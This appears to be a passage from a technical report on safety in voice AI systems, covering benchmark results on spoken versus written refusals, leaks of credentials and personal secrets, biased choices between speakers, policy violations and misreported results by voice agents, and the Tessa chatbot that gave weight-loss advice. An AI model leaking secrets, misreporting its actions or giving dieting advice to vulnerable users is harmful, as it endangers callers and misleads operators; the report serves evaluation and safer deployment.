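A developer who tested LLaMA-Omni only in text would have measured a refusal rate of 98.46% and had no reason to suspect a problem. The test could also exaggerate the problem, because Chen and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A refusal in other words would be counted as a failure to refuse, although a reply that apologised and then gave instructions would be counted as a refusal. Nonsense also counts as a failure to refuse, which matters most for Mini-Omni, whose answers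 to ordinary spoken questions averaged only 1.95 out of 5. Unusual phrasing and nonsense are unlikely to explain all 461 of LLaMA-Omni's missing refusals, but the share of its replies that would have helped someone do harm is unknown. The test also contained no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it can't measure over-refusal.

### Refusals, secrets and fairness in newer models

Newer speech models have largely closed this gap. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same material in text and speech, in English and Chinese. The models were Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o-Audio, and the open models Qwen3-Omni, Mimo-Audio and Kimi-Audio, plus versions of Qwen3-Omni and Mimo-Audio that reason before answering. Excluding deliberate attacks, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% in English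 text and 92.1% in clear speech. A language model judged the replies, so these figures don't depend on matching set phrases. The study didn't include LLaMA-Omni or VITA, so it shows that later models do better but not whether anyone fixed the earlier ones.

Other safeguards were less consistent. Wang and colleagues asked the models to repeat, format, check or save credentials such as account numbers, and counted a reply as a leak if it disclosed the credential. They ran a similar test with personal secrets, such as someone's health condition, sometimes asking the models to turn the secret into a public post.

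| Model | Credentials leaked, text | Credentials leaked, clear speech | Personal secrets leaked, text | Personal secrets leaked, clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 77.7% | 8.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 89.8% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6% | 69.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| Mimo-Audio | 81.2% | 74.9% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8% | 62.9% | 25.1% | 14.4% |

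Gemini 3 Pro's protection of credentials mostly disappeared in speech. The study presents this as a general weakness of safeguards learned from text, but in this table only the Gemini models got much worse. The open models leaked credentials slightly less often in speech, although they leaked so many in text that they had little protection to begin with. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified sensitive content in 98.0% of clear English recordings but still leaked 88.8% of the credentials in them.

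The standard for credentials is also strict. An airline agent would fail it by reading a booking code back to the caller to confirm it. A company that needs such confirmations should decide which details its system may say aloud, rather than aim for a leak rate of zero.

Leakage also varies with language. Gemini 3 Pro leaked 22.3% of personal secrets in English and 68.0% in Chinese when tested with varied voices and background sounds. It recognised 72.5% of the Chinese items as sensitive, so poor comprehension can't explain most of those leaks.

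To test fairness, the researchers described two people with identical qualifications but different demographic labels and asked which was more suitable. A fair reply treats them as equal or declines to choose. When asked who suited an occupation, Gemini 3 Pro replied fairly 56.4% of the time in English text but 31.5% in speech. Across the four kinds of question, the two Gemini models' rates of fair replies were 4 to 25 percentage points lower in speech. The open models' results varied too erratically to support a general conclusion. Kimi-Audio gave fair replies about competence 2.1% of the time in English text and 37.2% in speech.

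### Risks that only the sound reveals

VoxSafeBench also contains requests that are harmless as text but become risky because of the sound. In one, someone with a child's voice asks how to drill holes in a wall. In another, a person with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as acting on the audio cue if it mentioned the cue and then either declined or added a warning. They separately asked each model a direct question about the recording, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult.

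| Model | Identified child | Acted on child's voice | Identified slurred speech | Acted on slurred speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% | 61.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 92.0% | 18.5% | 81.6% | 25.9% |
| Mimo-Audio | 1.0% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 11.3% |
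| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 9.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% | 11.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.3% | 72.4% | 1.4% |

Qwen3-Omni identified the child in nine recordings out of ten but almost always answered as if the speaker were an adult. GPT-4o-Audio gave a direct answer to every question asked in a child's voice. Mimo-Audio rarely identified the child, so training it to respond carefully to children would achieve little until it can recognize them.

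The scoring is harsh in that a safe reply that never mentions the child gets no credit, and neither does an irrelevant one. Kimi-Audio acted on the child's voice in 0.3% of cases but gave a direct answer in only 33.3%. Most of its other replies were broken, off-topic or generic. The harsh scoring makes little difference for Gemini 3 Pro, because it answered 59.5% of the children directly.

The researchers took several steps to rule out other explanations. A text model and then a human reviewer checked that each request would normally deserve a direct answer. Annotators identified the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they reviewed and slurred speech in 98.0%, so the cues were easy to hear. Because most of the speech was synthetic, three adults also recorded the scripts for several other cues. Using these recordings changed the average rate at which the models acted on a cue by at most about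 three percentage points. That comparison didn't cover children's voices or slurring, where real speech may be harder for the models.

Writing the cue out made a large difference:

| Cue | Gemini 3 Pro, sound only | Gemini 3 Pro, cue in words | Qwen3-Omni (reasoning), sound only | Qwen3-Omni (reasoning), cue in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 39.5% | 85.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Child in the background | 42.5% | 75.0% | 49.3% | 68.0% |
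| Slurred speech | 76.1% | 92.0% | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| Angry speaker | 16.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 22.0% |
| Other people listening | 94.3% | 100% | 50.3% | 72.0% |

For children and slurred speech, much of the problem is therefore that the models identify the cue but don't use it. But when angry people asked about dangerous tools, both models usually failed to calm the situation first, even when the prompt stated the anger in words. A better connection between sound and response would not fix that, because the models haven't learned the right response in text either.

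Every one of these tests began with a reminder that the right answer might depend on the speaker, the manner of speaking and the background. The failures happened despite the reminder, so an instruction to pay attention to these cues isn't enough. A product without the reminder could do worse.

### What a cascade loses and gains by discarding the sound

Wang and colleagues didn't test a cascade, but they kept only requests that deserve a straight answer when judged by the transcript alone. A basic cascade, which passes only the transcript to its backbone, should therefore answer the child's question about the drill directly almost every time. Gemini 3 Pro's 39.5% is a clear improvement on that baseline, while GPT-4o-Audio's 0% is no improvement.

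A developer can put some of this information back in words, as X-Talk does with background sound. For example, the software could add "The speaker is a child" to the prompt when a separate classifier detects one. When the researchers gave three strong text models this sentence with the transcript, the safest model responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases. If the classifier detected 90% of children and its errors were unrelated to the text model's, the cascade would respond appropriately to about 83% of children ($0.90 \times 0.925$). This estimate, which has not been measured directly, is roughly double Gemini 3 Pro's rate from sound alone.

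The same method could work inside an end-to-end system. The software could first prompt Gemini 3 Pro to identify whether the speaker is a child, then include the answer in the prompt for the real reply. Multiplying its rates for the two steps gives about 71% ($0.831 \times 0.85$), up from 39.5%. The same calculation for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni gives 53%, up from 18.5%. The extra step would add delay to every call unless the system ran it in parallel or only once per conversation.

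False alarms limit how firmly the system should respond. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 callers are children, and the classifier detects 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for children. It would flag 18 children and 49 adults, so nearly three quarters of flagged callers would be adults. Suggesting that they get help with the drill would mildly annoy those adults, but refusing to talk to them would be much worse.

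Discarding the sound also protects users in some ways. When VoxSafeBench gave two equally qualified speakers different voices and asked which was more suitable, end-to-end models very often chose one. Gemini 3 Pro gave a fair reply to just 4.0% of the English questions about competence. This was partly because the prompt pushed the models to choose, but offering a neutral option still only raised the average rate of fair replies across models from 2.8% to 14.3%. A plain cascade would receive two identical transcripts, so it couldn't favor a speaker for their voice. It also couldn't estimate a caller's income from how they sound, which Gemini 3 Flash did correctly 51.7% of the time in a test where chance was 33.3%.

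Speech recognition errors can bring some of the unfairness back. The researchers discarded synthetic clips when Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong, which removed 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, but between 1.4% and 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. A cascade may therefore misunderstand some callers more often than others, even though its backbone doesn't receive their accent. Developers who restore vocal cues as text should also be selective about which ones they include. There is a safety reason to include that the speaker is a child, but including the caller's accent or gender would supply the kind of label that led models to make unfair choices in text.

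### How closely speech models follow their cascades

If a cascade is safe, a developer would like to assume that an end-to-end model with the same backbone is safe too. Billa provides the best evidence on how similar such systems are, though he tested classification and question answering, not safety. He paired Whisper with the backbone of each of three open speech models and compared each cascade's answers with those of the matching speech model, one by one.

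Ultravox and its cascade agreed closely. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic, 0.78 on common-sense questions, and 0.75 on judging whether a film review was positive. When both got a news story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors, the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the backbone's reasoning rather than the audio.

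Agreement depends considerably on whether the cascade uses the same language model as the speech model. On the common-sense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade built on a different language model was only 0.65. But Qwen2-Audio diverged even from its matched cascade, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.85 on the same tasks.

It seems reasonable to infer that safety training in Ultravox's backbone would mostly carry over to clear speech, though this is less certain for Qwen2-Audio. The inference needs testing, because a speech model that agrees with its cascade about news topics can evidently still differ from it in what it refuses. In VoiceBench, Qwen2-Audio kept its refusals despite diverging from its cascade on other tasks, while LLaMA-Omni lost nearly all of its refusals despite having the same backbone as the cascade it was compared with.

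Billa also gave Ultravox's hidden transcript to a separate copy of the backbone. Only about a third of the words in it appeared in the real transcript, yet the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (0.94). Agreement fell to 0.14 on film reviews, because small words such as "not" were often missing. A developer with access to the model's weights might therefore be able to run a topic filter on the hidden text to detect conversations about drugs, but the text would be a poor basis for telling "I want to hurt him" from "I don't want to hurt him".

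### Noise, accents and misheard details

Noise gave the cascades an advantage in Billa's tests. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, his strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. On film reviews and common-sense questions, the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of that cascade on film reviews in quiet conditions, but 5.6 points behind it with the chatter.

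Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary speech errors. When speakers corrected themselves, as in "the nocebo, I mean, the placebo", the Llama cascade's score fell by 3% and LLaMA-Omni's by 18%. Mispronounced words lowered every system's score, including the cascade's by 14% and VITA's by 34%. None of these experiments measured refusals or dangerous advice, but missing a correction could be risky when a caller says "I took ten, I mean two, tablets".

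More recent tests of complete voice agents suggest the opposite. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) used automated phone calls about flights, workplace benefits and IT support. It tested seven cascades, three speech-to-speech models, and two hybrids in which a model takes in audio and a separate component speaks its text. When the simulated caller had a French accent, the cascades' average task completion fell by 10 percentage points, but none of the speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. With the accent and café noise together, the cascades lost 19 points, while the speech-to-speech models lost no more than 5 on average.

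Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. A system can misrecognise several words of a news story and still identify the topic, but an airline agent needs every character of a booking code. Across the seven cascades, accuracy in transcribing names, codes and dates had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of tasks completed.

The choice of speech recogniser also seems to matter a great deal. With the accent and noise combined, the two cascades that used the recogniser Nova-3, one with GPT-5.4 and the other with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, both completed about 31 percentage points fewer tasks. The drop was less than 5 points for the cascade that used the recogniser Scribe. A stronger backbone didn't help with words that the recogniser had lost, so an operator whose callers have varied accents may gain more from replacing the recogniser than from changing the architecture.

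### Policy violations in complete voice agents

Bogavelli and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed company policy. For instance, the airline's rules required the agent to explain any fees and get the caller's explicit agreement before changing a booking. Evaluators flagged policy violations an average of 24.6 percentage points more often in conversations with speech-to-speech models.

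The table shows a broader measure called faithfulness, which also covers invented details and misreported results. A language model scored faithfulness, and its ratings agreed with human reviewers' ratings about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Architecture | Systems | Faithfulness | Tasks completed | Well-timed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 7 | 0.27–0.75 | 0.34–0.74 | 0.28–0.58 |
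| Hybrid | 2 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.47–0.67 | 0.02–0.42 |
| Speech-to-speech | 3 | 0.13–0.36 | 0.35–0.74 | 0.82–0.83 |

Speech-to-speech models timed their replies better but were less faithful. Bogavelli and colleagues caution that an agent whose calls break down early has fewer chances to violate a policy, and the speech-to-speech models completed 15.2 percentage points more conversations. This difference can explain only part of the faithfulness gap. If violations occurred only in completed conversations, and at the same rate in every architecture, the additional completions would account for at most 15.2 points of the gap, even if that rate were 100%, leaving more than 9 unexplained.

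The scoring method could account for some of the rest. For a cascade, the evaluator compared the agent's behaviour with the transcript its backbone received. For the other architectures, it used the words the caller was supposed to say. If a caller says "no" to a fee and a cascade's recogniser transcribes it as "yes", a backbone that charges the fee has followed its transcript, so the evaluator doesn't count an error against it. If a speech-to-speech model makes the same mistake, the evaluator does count an error. This is a fair way to locate faults, but the caller pays the fee in both cases. Comparing the risk to callers requires scoring every system against what the caller actually said.

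The sample of systems is small, with only three speech-to-speech models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. Each system handled 213 scenarios five times, so the scores for individual products are fairly precise. Among the ten cascades and speech-to-speech models, the three speech-to-speech models had the lowest, second-lowest and fourth-lowest faithfulness scores. If architecture made no difference, they would rank this low or lower about one time in 60. But the models also differ in size and age, and a cascade built on GPT-5.4-mini scored lower (0.27) than GPT-Realtime-1.5 (0.36).

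One pair of systems comes close to isolating the effect of input type. Both used Gemini 3 Flash, but the cascade gave it a transcript and the hybrid gave it audio. The cascade scored 0.46 for faithfulness and the hybrid 0.44, a difference well within the margins of error. The comparison is imperfect because the systems ran on different software and the evaluator scored them by the different rules above. Still, it suggests that direct access to audio doesn't by itself make an agent ignore policy, and that much of the gap may come from how particular speech-to-speech models were built and trained.

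The hybrid and the cascade differed more clearly when callers had a French accent. The hybrid's task completion rate fell by 15 percentage points, while the cascade's hardly changed. The difference in scoring rules can't have caused this, because the software determines task completion by comparing the final database with the correct one.

### Repairing either kind of voice system

In a cascade, the developer can apply text safeguards to the backbone as usual. An end-to-end model needs testing after each stage of audio training, with the same harmful requests in text and speech. If the model still refuses these requests in text but not in speech, as with LLaMA-Omni, the natural fix is to add spoken harmful requests with refusals to the training data. A speech synthesiser can easily produce the spoken requests. As with text, the data should also include similar but harmless requests, to limit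 over-refusal.

To teach a model to respond to cues such as a child's voice, developers need pairs of training recordings with the same words in different voices. For example, the model should give instructions to an adult who asks how to use a drill, but suggest that a child who asks the same question find an adult. Because the words are identical, the model has to use the voice to choose its answer. Billa proposes similar pairs for sincere and sarcastic speech, after finding that models retain information about pitch and loudness but make little use of it. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend organising safety data by cue instead of by topic. Neither tested the idea. Developers who create the pairs with a speech synthesiser should test the model on real recordings, in case it has learned to recognise only synthetic children's voices.

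Activation steering might help a model that refuses in text but not in speech, since the text refusals show that its backbone can still refuse. A developer could calculate the refusal direction from written requests and add it when the input is audio. But audio may produce different activations from text, so a steering strength that works for written requests could do nothing for spoken ones or make the model refuse everything. Steering also can't supply a missing cue, such as the speaker's age, so it would make the model more cautious with adults and children alike.

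Safety filters are easier to add to a cascade, which already has a transcript of the caller and the text of the reply. For a speech-to-speech model, the developer has to transcribe both sides of the conversation separately, and the transcript may differ from what the model responded to. If the recogniser writes "I took two tablets" and the model acts on "ten", the filter will check the wrong dose. A text-only filter will also miss that a caller sounds like a child, as it would in a plain cascade, unless something adds that cue to its input.

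Speech is slow enough to give a reply filter some time to work. The spoken AdvBench requests in VoiceBench averaged 12.1 words and 4.84 seconds, or about 2.5 words a second. At that speed, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say. In a cascade, the backbone can write the next sentence and the filter can check it while the caller listens to the current one, so only the check on the first sentence delays the reply. Even this delay may be unwelcome in some systems, since the three most accurate cascades in EVA-Bench already averaged more than five seconds to respond when they had to use a tool. A speech-to-speech model can also have its next sentence checked during playback if it generates audio faster than it plays it, but the filter then has to wait for a transcript too.

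A voice system can't take back words a caller has already heard, such as "You can safely take", whereas a text chatbot can delete half a sentence from the screen and try again. The filter should therefore hold back speech about medicines or money until it has checked at least a complete sentence, even if it lets small talk through as soon as it is ready.

Approving the text of a reply doesn't guarantee that the caller hears it correctly. Bogavelli and colleagues compared the agents' audio with the intended words and found that most errors involved codes and other strings of letters and numbers. Cascades scored 0.91 to 0.99 for accurate speech. Speech-to-speech models scored 0.98 to 1.00, but they had no intended text, so the evaluators checked only whether they spoke the important details correctly. For a dose or a payment, the system can send the figure to the caller's phone as text, which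 avoids mispronunciation and mishearing.

Checks on tool calls need the least adaptation. Even a speech-to-speech model sends a booking number to an airline's software as text, so the same code can block a forbidden refund in either architecture. The caller should still confirm the number on a screen or keypad.

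## Moving a deployed system to the other architecture

In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, because it had given users weight-loss advice. Tessa's designers had meant to rule this out by limiting it to replies that people had written in advance, but the company that ran it later added a component that could write new ones. Anyone who moves a working dialogue system to another architecture, or replaces only part of it, can lose a safeguard in the same way.

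### What changed in Tessa

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original Tessa, which took women at risk of an eating disorder through eight scripted conversations on subjects such as body image and exercise. X2AI, later called Cass, supplied the platform, which included a crisis module that responded to keywords and an algorithm that classified messages as positive or negative so that Tessa could choose a suitable reply. Because of that algorithm, Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, dispute that Tessa was rule-based. Although the algorithm could choose the wrong reply, it couldn't compose diet advice.

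Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 gave Tessa an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) describes the upgrade as replacing the prewritten setup, but Rauws's account suggests that Cass added the feature to that setup. Either way, Tessa could now answer users' questions with text that no eating disorder specialist had read.

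Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in May 2023. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after she sent the organization screenshots.

Cass clearly knew about the upgrade, which Rauws said NEDA's contract covered. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA and that it would not have approved the change. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Cass told NEDA. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led the research team, was no longer involved in developing Tessa. Four days before the withdrawal, Fortune (2023) was still reporting her description of a chatbot with a limited number of programmed responses. Even Rauws may not have understood the problem at first. In a statement to TheWrap (*Eating Disorder Chatbot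 Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*), Thompson quoted him as still trying to determine how "a closed system" had allowed such content.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity sent screenshots in which Tessa urged her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this advice came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had never written it. Rauws also said NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson didn't know which incident he meant. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Thompson's statement, in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), that NEDA had received no complaints before the last weekend in May.

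After the move, Tessa no longer had the safeguard of a closed set of replies. Rauws told The New York Times (*A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss*, 2023) that Tessa still had topic restrictions and advised users to consult a professional. Neither would reliably stop advice about calories, which is close to Tessa's subject. A general safety filter might also let this advice through, because it contains no insult or crisis keyword and can be reasonable for people who need to lose weight for their health. Tessa therefore needed a specific rule against weight-loss advice.

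According to The Wall Street Journal, Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that weekend. Rauws said the feature had broken its guidelines 0.1% of the time, which seems to be 25 divided by 25,000. If so, it understates how often the feature's replies were unhealthy, because the 25,000 probably include users' messages and scripted replies. If the generative feature wrote 1,000 of them, for example, 2.5% of its replies were unhealthy. The rate was probably higher among people who asked about their weight.

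NEDA could have detected the change with a simple check. Software can compare every message a scripted chatbot sends with the list of approved replies, allowing for inserted names, and raise an alarm when a message isn't on the list. The check doesn't need to judge whether the message is dangerous.

### A procedure for keeping track of safeguards

Before moving a system, the developer should work through these steps:

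1. List every safeguard in the current system.
2. Write down what each one relies on, such as a transcript, an intent label, a closed set of replies or access to the model's weights.
3. Mark the safeguards whose support will disappear or become less reliable.
4. Replace each marked safeguard, or record why the new system doesn't need it.
5. Rerun the old system's safety tests.
6. Add tests for failures that the old design made impossible.

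The first step is the easiest to get wrong, because some safeguards are side effects of a design. It helps to list the harms and work out what currently prevents each one. For Tessa, listing "gives diet advice" would have shown that the closed set of replies was the safeguard, and the sixth step would then have produced tests much like Maxwell's questions.

Safeguards can also depend on each other. Chan and colleagues reviewed Tessa's conversations every month for six months, spending at most 60 hours on about 157,000 messages, or roughly 1.4 seconds per message. They could presumably work this fast because they already knew most of Tessa's lines. Once a model writes the replies, someone has to read them. At ten seconds each, the 105,000 messages Tessa sent would take about 290 hours. A team that kept its old review hours would therefore lose much of the protection that reviews provide.

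Moving to a rented model can also remove a safeguard that was trained into the old model. For example, a clinic that had fine-tuned its own model to refuse medical questions would need to ask the supplier for similar training or use a filter instead.

### A clinic's appointment line

Suppose a clinic has a scripted telephone line that books, changes and cancels appointments. It wants to replace the whole pipeline with a speech-to-speech model that can send commands to the booking software. This invented example shows the result of the procedure:

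| Current safeguard | Relies on | After the move | Replacement | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians approve every reply | Closed set of replies | Gone | Safety training, a filter on the model's replies, and recordings for urgent advice | Ask about a medicine halfway through a booking |
| A mention of chest pain triggers an emergency message | Intent label | Gone | A separate recogniser and classifier that can stop the model and play the message | Mention chest pain while asking for an appointment next week |
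| The system checks identity before discussing appointments | Fixed order of steps | Gone | Booking software that releases nothing until the caller's details match | Claim to be the patient's husband |
| The caller confirms a cancellation | Separate choice of action | Survives if attached to the cancel command | Confirmation by keypad | Say "no" over loud traffic |
| A receptionist takes over after two misunderstandings | Recogniser's confidence score | Gone | Transfer on request, or after six turns without progress | Use a strong accent and look for confident wrong answers |
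| The script ignores everything except names, dates and doctors | Slots | Gone | Instructions that limit the subjects, plus the reply filter | Ask what a test result means |
| The software blocks double bookings | Booking command | Survives | None needed | Check whether the model announces a booking that the software rejected |
| Staff review calls every week | Transcript and log | Less reliable | Audio, a separate transcript and a record of every command | Plant ten faulty calls and count how many staff find |

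The emergency message is the hardest to replace. Instructing the speech-to-speech model to recognise emergencies is worthwhile, but it leaves the caller dependent on one model's judgment. A separate speech recogniser and classifier may catch a mention of chest pain that the model misses. They need to finish before the caller hears the model's answer, because someone who hears "Tuesday at ten is free" may hang up. If the check takes half a second, the clinic should probably accept that delay on every turn. It can also put the emergency number in a recorded greeting, which works whatever the model does.

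The identity check could become stronger. A mistake in the old script might have revealed an appointment to the wrong person. Like the bank agents that could only send queries, the new model can't reveal information the software withholds.

Some old tests will need rewriting. A test that checks whether "my chest feels tight" produces the intent "emergency" cannot run on a model that has no intents. The new version should check whether the caller hears the emergency message and whether the software books anything. Testers also need to speak the requests aloud, since some speech models refuse a written request but comply with the same request when it is spoken.

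A script gives the same reply whenever it reaches the same state, so running each test once is usually enough, but a model may answer the same input differently each time. If it gives dangerous advice in one call out of 1,000, a test of 200 similar calls has an 82% chance of missing the problem ($0.999^{200}$). The clinic would need about 3,000 calls without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Simulated callers make that many calls practical, but people should listen to a sample and to every call that mentions an emergency.

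### Moving from an end-to-end model to a script

Moving from an end-to-end system to a pipeline gives the developer a closed set of replies and a log of intents and actions. But the new system loses the end-to-end model's ability to respond sensibly to situations its designers didn't anticipate, along with any refusals the model learned in training. A voice system may also lose cues such as the sound of a child's voice.

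Chan and colleagues found many failures of this kind in Tessa's early scripts. When Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user set "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa congratulated them. The researchers replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording, which avoided rewarding the user for a harmful plan but still didn't address the plan.

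The crisis module could also misfire. When one user wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself", Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation kept repeating itself until she gave up. A new script therefore needs a reliable exit from every safety check, and tests with harmless messages that contain alarming words.

Conversations with the old end-to-end model are a good source of intents and test cases, because they show what real users say. Messages the script can't handle should get a neutral reply or go to a person. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot in everyday use, so users don't necessarily dislike a narrower system. The finding is from a survey of JEM's users and doesn't show that its replies were safer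 than a language model's.

### The combined effect of two safeguards

A developer who loses a strong safeguard may replace it with two weaker ones, as the clinic did when it replaced approved replies with safety training and a filter. Multiplying published results for each safeguard is not a reliable way to estimate their joint effect. In the provocation test by Xu and colleagues, for example, BlenderBot's unsafe-reply rate was 45.0% without safeguards, 24.4% with baked-in safety training, and 12.8% with a filter, but they didn't test the training and the filter together.

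Training left 54% of the unsafe replies and the filter left 28%. If the two worked independently, the filter would let through the same share of the trained model's unsafe replies as it did of the original model's:

$$45.0\% \times \frac{24.4}{45.0} \times \frac{12.8}{45.0} \approx 6.9\%$$

But the researchers used the filter's classifier to decide which training examples to change. If it labels both a polite insult about old people and the reply "I agree" as safe, the training data will keep "I agree" as the target reply, and the filter will also let it through when the chatbot is in use. Training may therefore mostly prevent replies that the filter would have caught anyway.

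BlenderBot gave unsafe replies in 81 of the 180 contexts. The filter alone left 23, and training alone reduced the total by 37. If the filter would have caught all 37 anyway, using both would still leave 23 unsafe replies, or 12.8% of contexts. If training were equally effective on the replies the filter misses and those it catches, it would prevent 10 or 11 of the 23 and leave unsafe replies in about 6.9% of contexts.

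The combined rate may lie between these figures, because a model that has learned to change the subject after obvious insults might also do so after a polite one that the classifier misses. It could even exceed 12.8%, because the trained model will write some new replies and the filter may miss unsafe ones among them.

The same test suggests that multiplication can accurately predict the combined effect of two safeguards trained on different data, as the topic filter and the safety filters were. The topic filter alone left 48 unsafe replies. With the safety filter added, multiplication predicts 13.6, and Xu and colleagues measured 14. With the filter trained on provoked bots instead, it predicts 5.9, and they measured 6. These close matches are partly luck, since the numbers are small and both combinations used the same topic filter and contexts.

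To settle the question for training and filtering, the researchers would need to run the combined system on the same 180 contexts and have people judge the replies. The 23 contexts where the filter alone failed would be the most informative. If the combined system failed in all 23, that would practically rule out independence, which predicts about 12 failures there. If training prevented five of the 23 failures and caused no new ones elsewhere, the combined system's failure rate would be 10.0%. A 95% interval for the share of failures prevented would run from about 7% to 44%, just below the 46% that independence predicts.

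A developer can reduce the overlap by training on the filter's mistakes. In their later work on BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues note that the chatbot's filter was running while they collected user conversations, so any unsafe reply in that data was one the filter had missed. The researchers could use human labels of those replies to train a better classifier and then find examples for safety training. Training on these examples should complement the original filter better than training on that filter's own labels.

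### Releasing the new system and going back

The clinic can begin by playing recorded calls to the new model without letting it answer patients or change bookings. Recordings can't show how callers would react to the model's replies, so staff should then call it themselves. After that, the clinic can let the model handle one simple task, such as moving an appointment, for 1% of callers, while the old script handles everything else.

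A small release will reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the clinic receives 1,000 suitable calls a day, a 1% release would handle only ten of them a day and take 300 days to reach 3,000. A 10% release would take 30 days. The clinic should therefore look for rare, serious failures in simulated calls rather than wait for patients to experience them.

A surge of new users can also make an old safety record misleading. According to The New York Times, just over 5,000 people used Tessa in its first 15 months, and then it received 28,000 messages in one holiday weekend. News about the closure of NEDA's helpline had attracted people who tested Tessa with questions about weight loss. A release plan should limit how quickly use can grow, so that staff have time to review the new conversations.

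For each turn, the clinic should log the audio, a separate transcript, any filter result, the commands sent to the booking software, and the software's responses. It should also log which component produced the reply and which version was running. With that information, NEDA and Cass could have determined whether Tessa's advice about snacks came from a script or a model. The recordings contain medical information, so the clinic should restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period.

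Suppose a caller asks to cancel Tuesday's appointment and the booking software cancels Thursday's. If the speech-to-speech model sent the software a command to cancel Tuesday's, the software made the mistake. If the command was for Thursday but the recording and transcript both contain "Tuesday", the model made it. The developer can repeat the request in a clearer voice and, if the model accepts text, in writing. If the model gets it right only in writing, the problem is probably in how it processes speech. These checks are less exact than a pipeline's log, but the developer can use them to decide whether to start with the audio, the model or the booking software.

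Supplier updates need the same attention as the original move. The clinic's contract should require written approval before the supplier changes the model or adds anything that can write replies, and the clinic should rerun its tests each time. Chan and colleagues recommend reviewing conversations even after a chatbot is considered finished, because changes can introduce unexpected faults. For example, users could no longer stop Tessa's messages after the team added a reminder.

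The clinic should decide before the release what would make it return to the old system. A single missed emergency or piece of dangerous medical advice could be enough. For less serious errors, it can set a limit based on the old system's performance. If the script booked the wrong appointment in 1% of calls, an equally good system would make about four such errors in its first 400 calls. It would make eight or more only about 5% of the time, so the clinic could switch back as soon as the new system made its eighth error in those calls.

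The clinic can go back only if the old system still works, so it should keep the old script running, make sure the script can read bookings made through the new model, and have enough receptionists to cover the change. NEDA disabled Tessa and did not return to the scripted version. It was also closing its telephone helpline, so people looking for help lost both services within weeks.
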